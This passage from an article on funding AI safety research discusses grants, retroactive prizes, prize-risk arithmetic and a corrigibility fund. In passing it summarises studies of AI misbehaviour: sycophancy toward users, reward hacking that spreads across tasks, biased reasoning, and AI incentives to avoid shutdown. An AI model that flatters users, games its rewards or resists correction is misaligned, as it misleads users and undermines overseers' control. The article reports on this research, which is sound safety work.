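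On 24 October he gave his remaining $200,000. By then Perez reported two finished papers, both submitted to ICLR, and three projects in progress. Perez had about six weeks of funds left and expected to spend faster because large experiments for the debate project were about to start. His transaction record on Manifund also shows a separate $100, which brings the total to $400,100. The two grants were about a fifth of the $2 million Manifund allocated in 2023.

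### What followed

Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) the same month. They found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and traced part of it to human preferences. They also tested the model that scored answers during the training of Anthropic's Claude 2. When a user had a misconception, the model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95 per cent of the time.

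The other ICLR submission, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos, Nava and colleagues, 2023), was not among the four projects in the proposal. It trained a simulated humanoid robot by using a model that matches images to text to score the robot's poses against a written description. The robot learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits.

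*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that people who read a debate between two models judged answers more accurately than people who heard from only one adviser. Making the debaters more persuasive also made a judging model more accurate. The paper won a best-paper award at ICML 2024. The reasoning project produced *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which trained GPT-3.5 to reason the same way whether or not a prompt contained a misleading hint. Training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others. On one difficult set of questions, the share of reasoning that was biased but sounded coherent fell from 27 to 15 per cent.

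The reward-hacking project produced a forum report, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers rewarded GPT-3.5 for cheating on some tasks and found that it then cheated, on average, 2.6 times as often on four others.

Perez had predicted that the reasoning paper would be out in about two months and that the other two projects would have public results within four. The debate paper came out on time, but the reasoning paper took about five months and the reward-hacking report about seven.

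The acknowledgements give a less tidy picture of who paid.

| Work | Date | In the proposal? | Funders and providers in the acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | October 2023 | Yes | OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, MATS, a British research council |
| Rocamonde and colleagues | October 2023 | No | Manifund, Open Philanthropy, ETH AI Center, Swiss and international science funders |
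| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | February 2024 | Yes | FAR.AI, Anthropic, OpenAI, MATS, academic and charitable funders |
| *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training* | March 2024 | Yes | FAR.AI, Anthropic, MATS, Open Philanthropy, Google Cloud and others |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | May 2024 | Yes | FAR.AI, Anthropic, MATS |

Only the robot paper names Manifund. The three later works name FAR.AI, which administered the grants, so Aschenbrenner's money may well have reached them through FAR.AI. The sycophancy paper names neither, although Perez said the first grant had helped finish it. Manifund may simply have been left out, or the grant may have paid for only a small part of the work.

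Divided among the 11 collaborators, $400,100 comes to about $36,400 each. The monthly figure is uncertain because Manifund dates the first payment only as "over 3 years ago". The proposal cites papers from July 2023, so the money probably arrived between then and 24 October. If it arrived at the start of August and was due to run out six weeks after the October update, it lasted about 18 weeks, at $4,400 per person per month. If it lasted only the two months Aschenbrenner expected, the figure is $9,100. Both are well below the $15,000 a month that Anthropic now provides for each fellow's compute.

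Even that range is rough. Manifund lists the grants as "compute and other expenses", so some of the money may not have gone on compute. Other funders were also paying for compute, and Perez said he might start projects with new collaborators, who would not be among the 11.

### Whether compute is the real constraint

Nobody seems to have surveyed independent safety researchers about their compute needs in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence comes from individual projects. In one strong example, Rocamonde and colleagues tried to teach their robot to kneel using four sizes of scoring model. The robot succeeded every time with the largest model and never with the other three, so a team that could afford only the smaller models would have reported that the method failed. Wong's cheap judge and Dietz's unrepeated training runs are milder cases of a lack of money limiting what researchers could learn.

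Research on reward hacking is a counterexample. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the open research group EleutherAI says it chose models with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) partly because they fit its compute budget, and at first could not get them to cheat. Wong got a model with 4 billion parameters to cheat, and the AI company Prime Intellect did the same with a 1-billion-parameter model in under 30 minutes, for less than $1 of compute. The three used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but EleutherAI probably needed a different loophole more than a bigger budget.

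AI companies already run many such experiments, as people who oppose spending more on compute often point out. In the year Dietz was developing his method, OpenAI trained models to write a confession after each answer, and Anthropic explored similar ways of making models admit to bad behaviour. Dietz and colleagues cite both. Unlike those methods, theirs keeps the honest personality switched off while the model works, so the everyday answers stay the same however suspicious that personality is trained to be. A company might have tried that too, but it would have had no obligation to publish the result. Outsiders can also give away their tools, as Wong did.

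For some safety questions, being outside a company is a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues used an internal version of an Anthropic model to generate 4,096 answers for each of 266 misconceptions, more than a million in all, and then used the company's private scoring model to choose among them. No compute grant could have bought an independent researcher access to either model. The team had access because some of its members worked at Anthropic.

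A deeper objection is that experiments on today's models miss the central problem. A future system's abilities might improve so abruptly that good behaviour in earlier tests no longer holds, and small experiments would give no warning. Perez's proposal rests on the opposite view, that researchers who deliberately produce a failure can learn what causes and prevents it, and can show sceptics that it happens. The reward-hacking report provides only modest support for that view, because at least half of its training prompts rewarded cheating, far more than in normal training, and the tricks it studied were simple. Cheaper processors won't resolve this disagreement, since anyone who accepts the objection has little reason to fund these experiments even at $100 each.

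Some donors who value experiments are still uneasy about spending $10,000 on a single one when the same money could do measurable good in global health. The usual reply is that a researcher's time costs far more than the compute, so if a project is worth a year of someone's time, another $10,000 is unlikely to change that. This argument works for Wong's $7,909 but is weaker for the Perez projects, where compute and other expenses may have come to $9,100 a month per person, more than many junior researchers earn.

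Time and supervision look scarcer than compute in several of these cases. Dietz had his API money in the first month but then had to fit the research around his paid work. Nanda wrote that his standard for mentoring someone is much higher than his standard for funding them, which makes sense for someone with more money to grant than time to mentor. Aschenbrenner funded compute for projects he chose largely because Perez was supervising them. According to *Regranting in 2026*, a $190,000 grant in January 2024, almost as large as either of the Perez grants, paid consultants to write a 3,600-question test of hazardous knowledge. The test is now the standard one for researchers who try to make models forget such knowledge.

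The clearest advantage of small compute grants is speed. Hobbhahn said he might fund, for example, a $5,000 top-up for a project facing a conference deadline, and that he meant to spend less than five minutes on each grant. A few thousand dollars can keep a project going when the people, the mentor and the code are already in place.

### Papers and counterfactual impact

The Perez grants contributed to five pieces of work, at an average of $80,000 each. Their counterfactual impact also depends on what would have happened without them. If there was a 75 per cent chance that another funder would soon have covered the same bills, the grants caused a quarter of the output on average, at a price of $320,000 per additional paper. The 75 per cent is invented, but the acknowledgements show that Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and OpenAI were all supporting parts of this work. Aschenbrenner was also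 asking OpenAI for credits himself, so his main contribution may have been to save 11 people some weeks of waiting.

The case that the money made a large difference is stronger for Dietz, who said that the $3,000 let him begin. Even so, he might have paid for the API calls from his freelance income and started a few months later. Nanda paid Wong months after she had finished her experiments, so the payment could not have caused them unless she ran them hoping that somebody would cover the bill.

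## The case for paying for research after it is done

The argument for retroactive payment begins with what funders know when they commit their money. Nanda could read Wong's results before he paid her, while Aschenbrenner had to back the Perez projects largely on his opinion of Perez.

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the team behind Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, argued for funding public goods after they are made. Public goods such as free software earn their makers little because anyone can use them without paying. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* (2024), a review by a team that studies Optimism's funding rounds, quotes Buterin's central principle: "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful".

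Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* describes retroactive funding as a way to give public goods an "exit", which in business is when a start-up's early backers sell their shares and get their money back. Nobody buys a free tool, so Buterin and Optimism proposed that a well-funded "oracle" act as the buyer, reviewing finished projects and paying for the useful ones.

Other people had reached the idea earlier. *Lewis Carroll Invented Retroactive Public Goods Funding In 1894*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, counts at least five modern inventions of the idea, starting with a New Zealand economist's "social impact bonds" in 1988. It also quotes Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*, where a character called Mein Herr praises universities that examine scholars after 30 or 40 years and only then pay them. The narrator objects that this makes a scholar "live most of his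 life on nothing". Mein Herr replies that shopkeepers sell to scholars on credit, and cut off anyone who seems to be getting too ignorant to win the money.

### Further reasons to wait for results

Under a grant system, applicants have to write a plan for every project and funders have to read it, even if the project will fail. A funder who pays afterwards can ignore most failures, because few people request payment for them. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, made this case for the Impact Purchase, a scheme that bought credit only for finished projects. They expected that evaluating results would take less work than predicting them, and that the buyer would have less need to check that people kept to their plans. They also thought the scheme would reward good work rather than good fundraising.

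The saving is smaller if many people with mediocre results apply. Optimism's third round admitted more than 600 projects, and its voters felt overwhelmed.

Retroactive payment can also reward results that nobody foresaw. An evaluator sets a grant based on the plan, and the amount stays the same even if the project turns out to be ten times as useful as expected. Neuronpedia, for example, raised $2,500 as a proposal, but a retroactive funder could pay according to how widely people now use it.

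People without credentials may benefit too. An evaluator who reads a plan from a stranger has to guess whether the stranger can carry it out, and usually relies on degrees, references and past employers. With a finished paper, the evaluator can judge the work itself. *Should grants fund EA projects retrospectively* is a forum post about paying for projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. One commenter on the post thought the biggest effect would be on poorer people without jobs in the field, particularly those whose disabilities let them work only some of the time.

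### What a late payment can change

A donor who wants more research, not just better-paid researchers, might object that paying for finished work, as Nanda did, produces no additional research. Whether that objection is right depends on why the donor pays.

One possible reason to pay for finished research is fairness. A researcher did useful work at her own expense, other people benefited, and a funder would have paid beforehand if it had known how the work would turn out. The objection that paying afterward changes nothing doesn't apply here, because a debt is owed either way. But fairness gives a donor trying to reduce AI risk no reason to prefer this payment to a grant for new work.

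Another reason to pay for finished research is to let the researcher continue working. *Regranting in 2026* gives two examples, both from Manifund. Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when two regrantors gave him $25,000, which paid for another six. Rob Long received five weeks of funding so that, instead of applying for jobs, he could research whether AI systems might be conscious. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million, and he called the grant "absolutely clutch". These payments changed what happened next, so the objection does not defeat this reason. However, the reason supports a prospective grant to someone with good finished work, and the sum should depend on what the person needs for the next project. A commenter on the forum post similarly said that much ordinary funding is already retrospective because evaluators look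 at what applicants did before.

The last reason is that if researchers see funders pay for good work that was done without funding, more of them may start such work. The forum post's author once thought retrospective funding was a mistake, because nobody can change the past, but gave up that view because of this incentive. Christiano and Grace (2015) argued in *The effect of purchasing a certificate* that the incentive could work especially well on altruistic people. Such people will probably also spend the money on more good work.

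Retroactive payment creates an incentive only if researchers expect it when deciding what to work on. The first payments in any scheme therefore mostly reward work that people would have done anyway, but they give the funder a reputation for paying. Even if Wong expected nothing, Nanda's payment may encourage the next researcher who reads the grant page. One commenter compared retroactive funding to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others do it too. A single funder who pays now and then has little effect on researchers' plans.

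Another commenter doubted that paying people retrospectively makes sense unless funding will grow. People who worked for little have already shown that they are willing to, so paying them later is useful mainly as a sign to others that future pay will be better. AI safety funding does seem to be growing, since the field's listed funders roughly tripled their giving in a year. But the commenter added that if people dislike risk and the funder has the money now, it should probably make more grants up front instead.

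The three reasons lead to different rules about whom to pay. The forum post suggests deducting earlier funding, so that a project worth $5,000 that already has $4,000 gets at most $1,000. It also suggests giving nothing extra to an excellent researcher who already works full time and has a personal assistant, because more money could hardly increase her output. Both rules suit a funder who wants people to be able to continue. Fairness supports the deduction, but it gives no reason to exclude that researcher if she did some of her work unpaid. If the aim is to create an incentive, the deduction has a drawback, because a researcher who expects a $5,000 reward gains only certainty by raising $4,000 first.

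### What the researcher has to risk

Certainty about payment can be worth a lot. Suppose a researcher is considering an unpaid project that will cost $15,000, mostly in living expenses, which is close to what the Manifund applicant requested for six months. The researcher has a 20 per cent chance of winning a prize and must spend the money whether or not they win.

Someone who cares only about the average result, whom economists call risk-neutral, breaks even when the chance of winning times the prize equals the cost. With *p* for the chance and *c* for the cost:

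*p* × prize = *c*

prize = *c* / *p* = $15,000 / 0.2 = $75,000

Over five projects like this, the researcher would on average spend $75,000 and win one prize. The funder would pay the same as for five $15,000 grants but would examine only one result. Assuming, as before, ten hours per small request and $100 per hour, this would save about $4,000 in staff time.

Few people can sensibly judge a gamble by its average payoff alone. If the researcher has $40,000 in savings, failure leaves $25,000. Losing that $15,000 would hurt more than an extra $15,000 on top of a large prize would help. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which measures how well off people are by the logarithm of their wealth. In this model, halving someone's wealth does the same harm whether they start with $40,000 or $4 million.

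The researcher can keep the $40,000 by turning the project down. Taking it on leads to $25,000 in four cases out of five, and to $25,000 plus the prize in the fifth. The prize is just large enough when the average utility of trying equals the utility of staying out:

0.8 × ln(25,000) + 0.2 × ln(25,000 + prize) = ln(40,000)

Multiplying by five and moving the first term to the other side gives:

ln(25,000 + prize) = 5 × ln(40,000) − 4 × ln(25,000)

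Undoing the logarithms turns the multiples into powers:

25,000 + prize = 40,000⁵ / 25,000⁴ = 40,000 × 1.6⁴ ≈ 262,000

The prize therefore has to be about $237,000, more than three times what the risk-neutral person needs. The 1.6 is the researcher's savings divided by what would be left after a failure, and the fourth power comes from the four failures for every success. The required prize grows very quickly as the project's cost approaches the researcher's total savings.

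| Savings before the project | Prize needed for a $15,000 project with a 20 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5.1 million |
| $30,000 | $465,000 |
| $40,000 | $237,000 |
| $100,000 | $107,000 |
| $1 million | $77,000 |

In this model, no prize is large enough to make the risk worthwhile for someone with $15,000 or less, because failure would leave them with nothing. That is too pessimistic, since real people can often move in with family or find a job. A good paper can also help a career even if it wins no prize, and many researchers enjoy the work. But the model also assumes that the winner gets the money immediately, when it may take a year or more to arrive.

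Prizes can still cost less than grants when researchers know their own chances better than the funder does. Suppose half of the applicants have a 20 per cent chance of success, the other half have a 5 per cent chance, and the funder can't tell which is which. If it gives each applicant $15,000, one project in eight succeeds, so each success costs $120,000. A prize of $107,000 would attract only the better half, provided they had at least $100,000 in savings. Researchers with $40,000 in savings would still need a prize twice as large as the grants' cost per success. Overconfidence also weakens the advantage, because people with a 5 per cent chance may believe they have a 20 per cent chance.

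A funder can reduce the risk by spreading its money more widely. The forum post recommends paying many projects, each in proportion to how far its value exceeds the funding it has already received, rather than giving everything to one winner. If half the projects win, the researcher with $40,000 needs a prize of only $39,000, and the funder's average cost per project falls from about $47,000 to $19,500.

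An advance works even better. With $10,000 up front, the same researcher risks only $5,000 and needs a prize of about $33,000 at the original 20 per cent chance of winning it. The advance and prize cost the funder an average of about $16,600 per project, not much more than a full grant. The forum post also acknowledges that projects with equipment to buy need money beforehand.

Risk matters much less when the work is cheap. For a project that costs $1,500, the researcher with $40,000 needs a prize of about $8,100, against $7,500 for someone risk-neutral. Retroactive payment therefore suits short essays, small replications and weekend experiments, but these are also the projects people are most likely to do without any reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* makes this criticism of simple retroactive prizes, arguing that at best they would encourage a few people to do cheap things they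 might have done anyway.

Six months of work for a possible prize is therefore affordable mostly for people with large savings, a partner's income or a job that leaves them enough free time. A newcomer without credentials may have the same chance of winning but no way to pay the rent in the meantime. Investors could take on the risk, as Carroll's shopkeepers did, and impact certificates are an attempt to arrange this.

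### Whether the funder will keep its promise

Those calculations assume the funder always pays when the work deserves it. If the researcher thinks there is a one in five chance that it won't, the chance of getting paid falls from 20 to 16 per cent. The researcher with $40,000 then needs a prize of about $447,000 instead of $237,000. If the researcher thinks there is a one in two chance that the funder won't pay, the prize needed is $2.7 million.

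Such doubts are reasonable, because once the research exists, the funder has what it wanted. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a funder who hasn't announced its terms can save money by finding a flimsy reason not to pay. Concern for its reputation may stop it, but only if it wants to run the scheme again and outsiders can see whom it refused.

Even an honest funder may fail to pay. *Impact Markets* describes how a foundation could appoint a more cautious chief executive who approves fewer projects, or could lose interest in a whole field. It also suggests that the employee who sets the payments might get credit for keeping costs down but no blame for discouraging future projects.

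Optimism shows how this can happen even when the money is there. It reserved about 859 million of its OP tokens, a fifth of the total supply, for retroactive funding. According to its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026), it had committed 81.4 million, less than a tenth of the reserve, by August 2026. It had also paused the programme and expected to release no more tokens through it between May 2026 and April 2027. Optimism said it wanted to evaluate what the earlier payments had achieved and make sure any future ones served its strategy. In the discussion of its *Proposal to Align the OP Token with Superchain Success*, it said the pause was also meant to slow the release of new tokens.

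Optimism had not promised any particular developer a payment, and its budget still describes the remaining 777.6 million tokens as preserved for future rewards. But Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* mentions a proposal to reallocate some or all of them. A developer who started work in 2025 hoping for a reward in 2026 would have had no claim to the tokens. Reserving money shows that a funder can pay, but does not oblige it to pay by a certain date.

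A fixed prize pot with a closing date is more convincing. The researcher knows somebody will get the money, though each project's likely share shrinks as more people compete. Several funders can also make the promise together. For the 2024 ACX Grants, *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* lists five funders that planned to award prizes a year later, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Together the five gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, and no project depended on just one of them. The wait was also fairly short. If the prizes had been due three years later, the Long-Term Future Fund would have closed before it could pay.

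Clear terms make it harder for a funder to refuse payment, but research results are hard to specify in advance. *Impact Markets* suggests a loose scale. A funder might pay $500,000 for an important insight into AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and $100,000 for a minor but useful one, and would name earlier insights of each size as examples. One of the post's reviewers also suggested that funders publish what they would have paid for a long list of past projects.

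More precise terms encourage people to satisfy the wording rather than the purpose. If a funder offers $500 for each person educated in a subject, a self-interested teacher will do the least that still counts as education. Terms precise enough to hold a funder to its promise also discourage researchers from pursuing anything the terms don't cover, so the funder loses some of the unforeseen results it hoped to reward.

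### Popularity, credit and luck

People can reward only work they have noticed. In Optimism's third round, a project received nothing unless at least 17 voters supported it. The voters had trouble telling weak projects from good but little-known ones, and projects near the threshold campaigned for votes. The *Lessons learned* review concluded that very large rounds turn into popularity contests. Safety research has the same problem. Hundreds of papers may cite a new benchmark, while a negative result that keeps three teams from trying an approach that doesn't work may be mentioned only in their private messages.

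Optimism tried two remedies in later rounds. In the fourth, people voted on which measurements of use should count instead of voting on projects. They found this much easier, but the measurements missed quality and worked badly for the newest kinds of software. In the fifth, each voter judged one category of 20 to 30 projects, and Optimism grouped voters by expertise. Experts and non-experts chose quite differently, and about 80 per cent of the voters who answered a survey afterwards preferred the experts' choices. A small expert panel is probably the better model for AI safety, where use is hard to count. Researchers would again depend on the opinions of a small group, although the group would at least be judging finished work.

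Funders must also decide who deserves the credit. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3 learnings reflections* reports that the top project in the third round, Protocol Guild, received 660,000 OP, or about 6,000 OP for each of its more than 100 full-time contributors. The 112 people who applied as individuals received about 15,000 OP each. In the fifth round, teams had a reason to divide their work into several entries. The review estimates, from its author's memory, that a small project typically got 1 to 2 per cent of the money and a large one 3 to 5 per cent, so a large project that entered as five small ones could have received 5 to 10 per cent.

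A prize for one of the Perez papers would be harder to allocate, because the people who ran the experiments, the supervisor who chose the problem and the donors who paid for the compute could each say that the paper would not exist without them. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Implicit causal accounting vs. Explicit causal accounting*, proposed that contributors agree openly on how much of a project each is responsible for. Researchers could do this before they start, when nobody knows whether there will be a prize. Christiano and Grace acknowledged that explicit accounting could also reduce the amount of altruistic work people do.

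Prizes also reward luck. If 100 researchers of equal ability each try two projects, and each project has a 20 per cent chance of success, about four of them will succeed both times. Those four will look like the best of the group to a funder who judges only results. This does little harm to the incentive as long as better work has a better chance of winning. It matters more when evaluators treat a prize as proof of skill and give the winner a large grant.

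One proposed remedy, described in a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, is "attributed impact", under which a project never gets more credit than people expected it to deserve beforehand. It was designed mainly to discourage gambles that could do serious harm, but it would also stop a lucky project from collecting a fortune. Using it to pay researchers would require someone to estimate what people expected before the work began, which brings back the prediction that retroactive payment was supposed to avoid. It would also rule out extra rewards for unforeseen results.

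### Judging alignment research in hindsight

*Impact Markets* illustrates how easy hindsight can be with penicillin, which obviously worked, and flying cars, which obviously didn't. Alignment research seldom produces such clear cases. We now know that Dietz's method exposed cheating in a model built to cheat, but evaluators would still have to predict whether it would expose a much more capable system that was hiding its aims. Evaluators who disagreed at the start about whether experiments on today's models are useful will probably still disagree after reading Dietz's paper.

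Successful prevention is even harder to judge. *Impact Markets* gives the example of lobbying that stops a pandemic, which then "quietly fails to happen". If no AI system causes a catastrophe in the next ten years, researchers could disagree about whether a particular safety method helped or there was never much danger. Even a catastrophe wouldn't show that the method was useless, because a company may have ignored it.

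Funders have not solved this problem even where outcomes are easier to measure. In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues report that more than $150 million was given out in the Ethereum ecosystem over six years, some of it retroactively, and still list measuring outcomes among the unsolved problems. Much of that money went to software whose users and transactions anyone can count. After four rounds of retroactive funding, the *Lessons learned* review likewise found no data yet showing that it produces better outcomes. Buterin's principle may still be true, since people can agree more easily about the past than about the future and still not agree very much about the past.

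For small grants, a little hindsight may be enough. When a stranger asks for $15,000, much of the evaluator's uncertainty is about whether they can design an experiment, finish it and report it honestly. Finished work largely settles that, and after a few months it may also be clear whether the code runs and whether others can repeat the result or are using the work. An evaluator can then rank ten papers on the same subject without working out how much each reduced the risk of catastrophe. The review found that people were good at judging which of two projects was more valuable but bad at judging by how much, which favours a few fixed prizes over a separate price for every paper.

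Waiting longer would improve the evidence, but every extra year makes the prize less useful to someone living on savings. It also delays the signal to other researchers, who may by then be studying different models. A funder could pay for sound work within months and make a second payment years later if the work proves important. The researcher would get some money while it still helped, but the second payment would depend on the funder still existing and caring about the subject.

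## Retroactive prizes and back payments in practice

In 2026 Max Harms, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened a fund that pays for research on corrigibility, either before or after the work is done. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls an AI's goal corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. Most goals do give such an incentive, because an AI will usually achieve more of its goal if nobody interferes.

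*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* promised at least $200,000 for 2026, roughly half in grants and half in prizes. Peter McCluskey, a long-time donor to alignment work, provided the money to launch the fund. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons, holds the money and formally approves each payment, but in practice Harms, an unpaid volunteer, decides alone.

Researchers apply for the grants in advance, now through Lightcone Commons, but they don't have to apply for the prizes. Harms watches research forums and preprint sites for good work done in 2026, and anyone can email him a suggestion. The same piece of work can win more than once, and if the fund continues, he plans to reward research from earlier years too. He hopes a grant will get a project started and prizes will support it more fully once he can see that it is good.

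### The eight grants

More than 100 people applied by the first deadline, 23 August, and asked for about $2.5 million. Harms gave eight grants totalling $132,000, about 5% of the amount requested.

| Recipient | Project | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | A benchmark for corrigible behaviour, and training open models to show it | $35,000 |
| Florian Dietz | A separate channel through which a model can report its own misbehaviour | $20,000 |
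| Jared Glover | Mapping how models represent corrigibility internally | $20,000 |
| Rubi Hudson's group, Principled Agents | Identifying the considerations that drive an AI's actions | $20,000 |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | A formal definition of corrigibility, with proofs | $20,000 |
| Alfaxad Eyembe | Games about correcting an AI | $12,500 |
| Ben Saudek | Training a model to have corrigibility as its only goal | $3,000 |
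| Nick R. | A pilot study of AIs that override people for their own good | $1,500 |

Two of these grants went to people largely because of work they had already finished. Harms had enjoyed the paper Dietz wrote after raising $3,000 on Manifund, and cited Dietz's track record as a reason for the new grant. Harms was even more impressed by Hudson's paper, and described the $20,000 for Principled Agents partly as a vote of confidence meant to encourage bigger funders.

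Harms also published an unusually detailed account of how he judged the applications. He read each one and rated about 75 per cent as not promising, 15 per cent as promising and 10 per cent as very promising. He then gave Anthropic's Claude a written description of his method and asked for a second opinion on 93 of the applications, one at a time.

Claude gave the same rating as Harms 73 per cent of the time, but Harms calculated that rating every application "Not Promising" would have matched his ratings more often. In about a fifth of cases, one of them saw promise and the other saw none. After another look, Harms adopted Claude's rating on 13 per cent of all the applications, or about 12 of them, most of which he had at first liked. In another 4 per cent, he added something to the method and Claude changed its rating, and in 3 per cent he overruled Claude.

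So a second reader changed an expert's mind about one application in eight. The new ratings may still have been wrong, since Claude was working from Harms's own description of what he wanted and could sometimes see how he had replied to the applicant. But a manager working alone would have kept all 12 of the original ratings. The check took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and Harms spent much of that time doing other things.

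Harms relied heavily on what he could learn about the applicants. Many applications read as though an AI had written them, and some cited his work in ways he thought were superficial and meant to flatter him. He held video calls with a few finalists he was unsure about. Finished research can have the same problem, and Harms treats signs of AI writing as a warning in papers too. As AI gets better at producing plausible papers, a judge of past work will need to check more than whether a paper exists and reads well.

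### Conflicts of interest in a very small field

The fund's rules bar Harms from paying himself, his family or anyone who currently works at MIRI. This is a drawback because MIRI employs some of the few people who think about corrigibility professionally.

The rules do not cover looser ties. Kahn first wrote to Harms in March, after hearing him on a podcast, and became one of the main people Harms discussed his ideas with. Saudek got in touch the same way and spent the summer writing about the subject. Glover joined a research group that Harms runs. A rule against funding anyone Harms already talks to would have excluded several of the strongest applicants. Harms thinks the ideal person to fund is an outsider who cared about the subject before there was money in it.

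Harms also promotes his own theory. He argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, and three of the eight grants fund work directly on that idea. Applicants need not agree with it, and he expects to disagree with some of the people he funded. Still, he proposed the theory, chose who would test it and will judge whether the tests deserve a prize. A second judge from outside his circle would help more at the prize stage, when a grantee may have to report that the theory failed.

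### What the prizes have paid for

Before the August deadline, Harms had given $27,000 in prizes to six researchers, an average of $4,500. He did this mostly to get used to the process and the paperwork, and had not yet decided whether to announce the winners' names. He planned to give another $40,000 at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December.

When the fund awarded those first six prizes, it had received only three emails about prizes, so Harms probably found some of the winners himself. One advantage of a prize without an application is that it can pay researchers who are bad at promoting their work or have never heard of the fund.

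Retroactive payment works only if the judge notices the research. Even Harms, who follows corrigibility research closely, missed Hudson's October 2025 paper when it came out, though the word "corrigibility" was in its title. A judge covering all of AI safety would presumably miss much more. Researchers with friends who can recommend their work would then have an advantage, as well-connected people do in getting grants.

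Harms set aside some of the prize money for a critic of corrigibility. Critics object to the whole field because a corrigible superintelligence would obey whoever controlled it. One commenter on the announcement argued that unless the problem of untrustworthy humans is solved first, public progress on corrigibility will slightly raise the chance of a good future but greatly raise the chance of astronomical suffering. Harms replied that institutions can limit power, for example by having a governing body review and block commands before an AI carries them out. He admitted that his sketch had gaps, and said that a good enough argument against corrigibility research could win a prize.

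It is reassuring that Harms, as the judge, is willing to pay for arguments against his own view. A prize suits this because few critics would ask a corrigibility fund for a grant to show that it should close. But critics have to trust Harms to be fair, and there is no panel to appeal to.

Prizes are less useful for steering people towards neglected questions. Harms was surprised that almost nobody proposed philosophical work, mathematical formalisation, or research on how training for corrigibility might affect the AI's welfare. In a grant round, he can say so and ask for better proposals next time. Several of the eight grantees first sent him drafts that he discouraged, then came back with much better ones. A prize judge can also ask for work on these topics, but someone still has to do months of unpaid work before there is anything to judge.

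### Back payments on Manifund

Some grants on Manifund pay for work already done, outside any prize scheme. The best-documented is Nanda's $7,909 grant for Wong's experiments on reward hacking. In 2025 another grant paid for a workshop poster that had already been presented, and Alex Lintz received a mostly retroactive grant for strategy work.

Harms sets his prizes according to how good he thinks the research is, whereas Nanda paid the exact amount of Wong's bill for processors and API use. This made the evaluation much easier, because Nanda only had to decide whether the work was worth at least what it had cost, rather than put a price on the paper or compare it with every other paper of the year.

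The drawback is that a researcher can never come out ahead. If *c* is the cost of the work and *q* is the chance that somebody will later cover it, the average gain is:

*q* × *c* − *c*

Researchers who can only recover their costs lose money on average unless payment is certain. Had Wong thought she had an 80 per cent chance of being paid $7,909, she would still have expected to lose about $1,580 on average. People will accept that loss if they wanted to do the research anyway, to help their careers or because they think it matters. Covering costs afterwards makes the research less expensive for them, but it gives nobody a financial reason to begin. BlueDot's early grants also reimbursed people, but BlueDot approved the expense beforehand, which removed most of the risk.

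Strategy work is harder to pay for retroactively. The main cost is usually the author's time, which has no receipt, and there is no code or experiment to rerun to check the conclusion. A regrantor has to judge the argument or find out whether it changed what anyone did. One who already follows the author's work can do this fairly quickly, so back payments for strategy will probably go mostly to people a regrantor knows.

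### Contests that ask for new work

Contests also pay after the work, but they set a question and a deadline. Entrants know about the prize beforehand, so a contest is a better test of whether money attracts effort. Judges usually decide soon after the deadline, before anyone has used the work, so contests provide less evidence of whether funders can recognise valuable research in hindsight.

The AI Alignment Awards were a contest of this kind, covering corrigibility and goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* invited new research proposals from people with or without experience in AI safety. It advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but said most would be between $1,000 and $20,000.

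*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions. Five won honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, and seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, including $11,000 for Thane Ruthenis. About one entry in ten won something, and the top prize was less than a sixth of the advertised maximum. The prizes must have totalled between $57,000 and $101,000, or about $480 to $860 per submission. That may be enough for a proposal someone can write in a few days, but it would not pay for carrying the proposal out, which the contest did not require.

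An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, paid even less. Its organizers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, reported in *From Announcement* that the first round received more than 40 entries over two months at the end of 2017. They were so pleased that they paid the six winners $15,000 in total, three times what they had planned. They had not promised the extra $10,000, so it cannot have attracted any of those entries, but it may have attracted some to the next round.

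Comments on the prize suggest that time and money affected who could compete. One person said they hadn't entered because they had a job and thought they would need about a month of work to win. A winner of a later round had developed the idea in spare time between coursework and unrelated research, while working as a teaching assistant because there was no research money during the school year. Another commenter concluded that beginners need small, steady rewards more than a single large, uncertain one.

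In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. It received 135 entries and gave first prizes of $50,000. It also gave a retroactive prize of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had not entered the contest, for a newly published study in which experts and skilled forecasters debated the chance that AI or another threat would destroy humanity. Open Philanthropy, which had not specifically funded the study, called it the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

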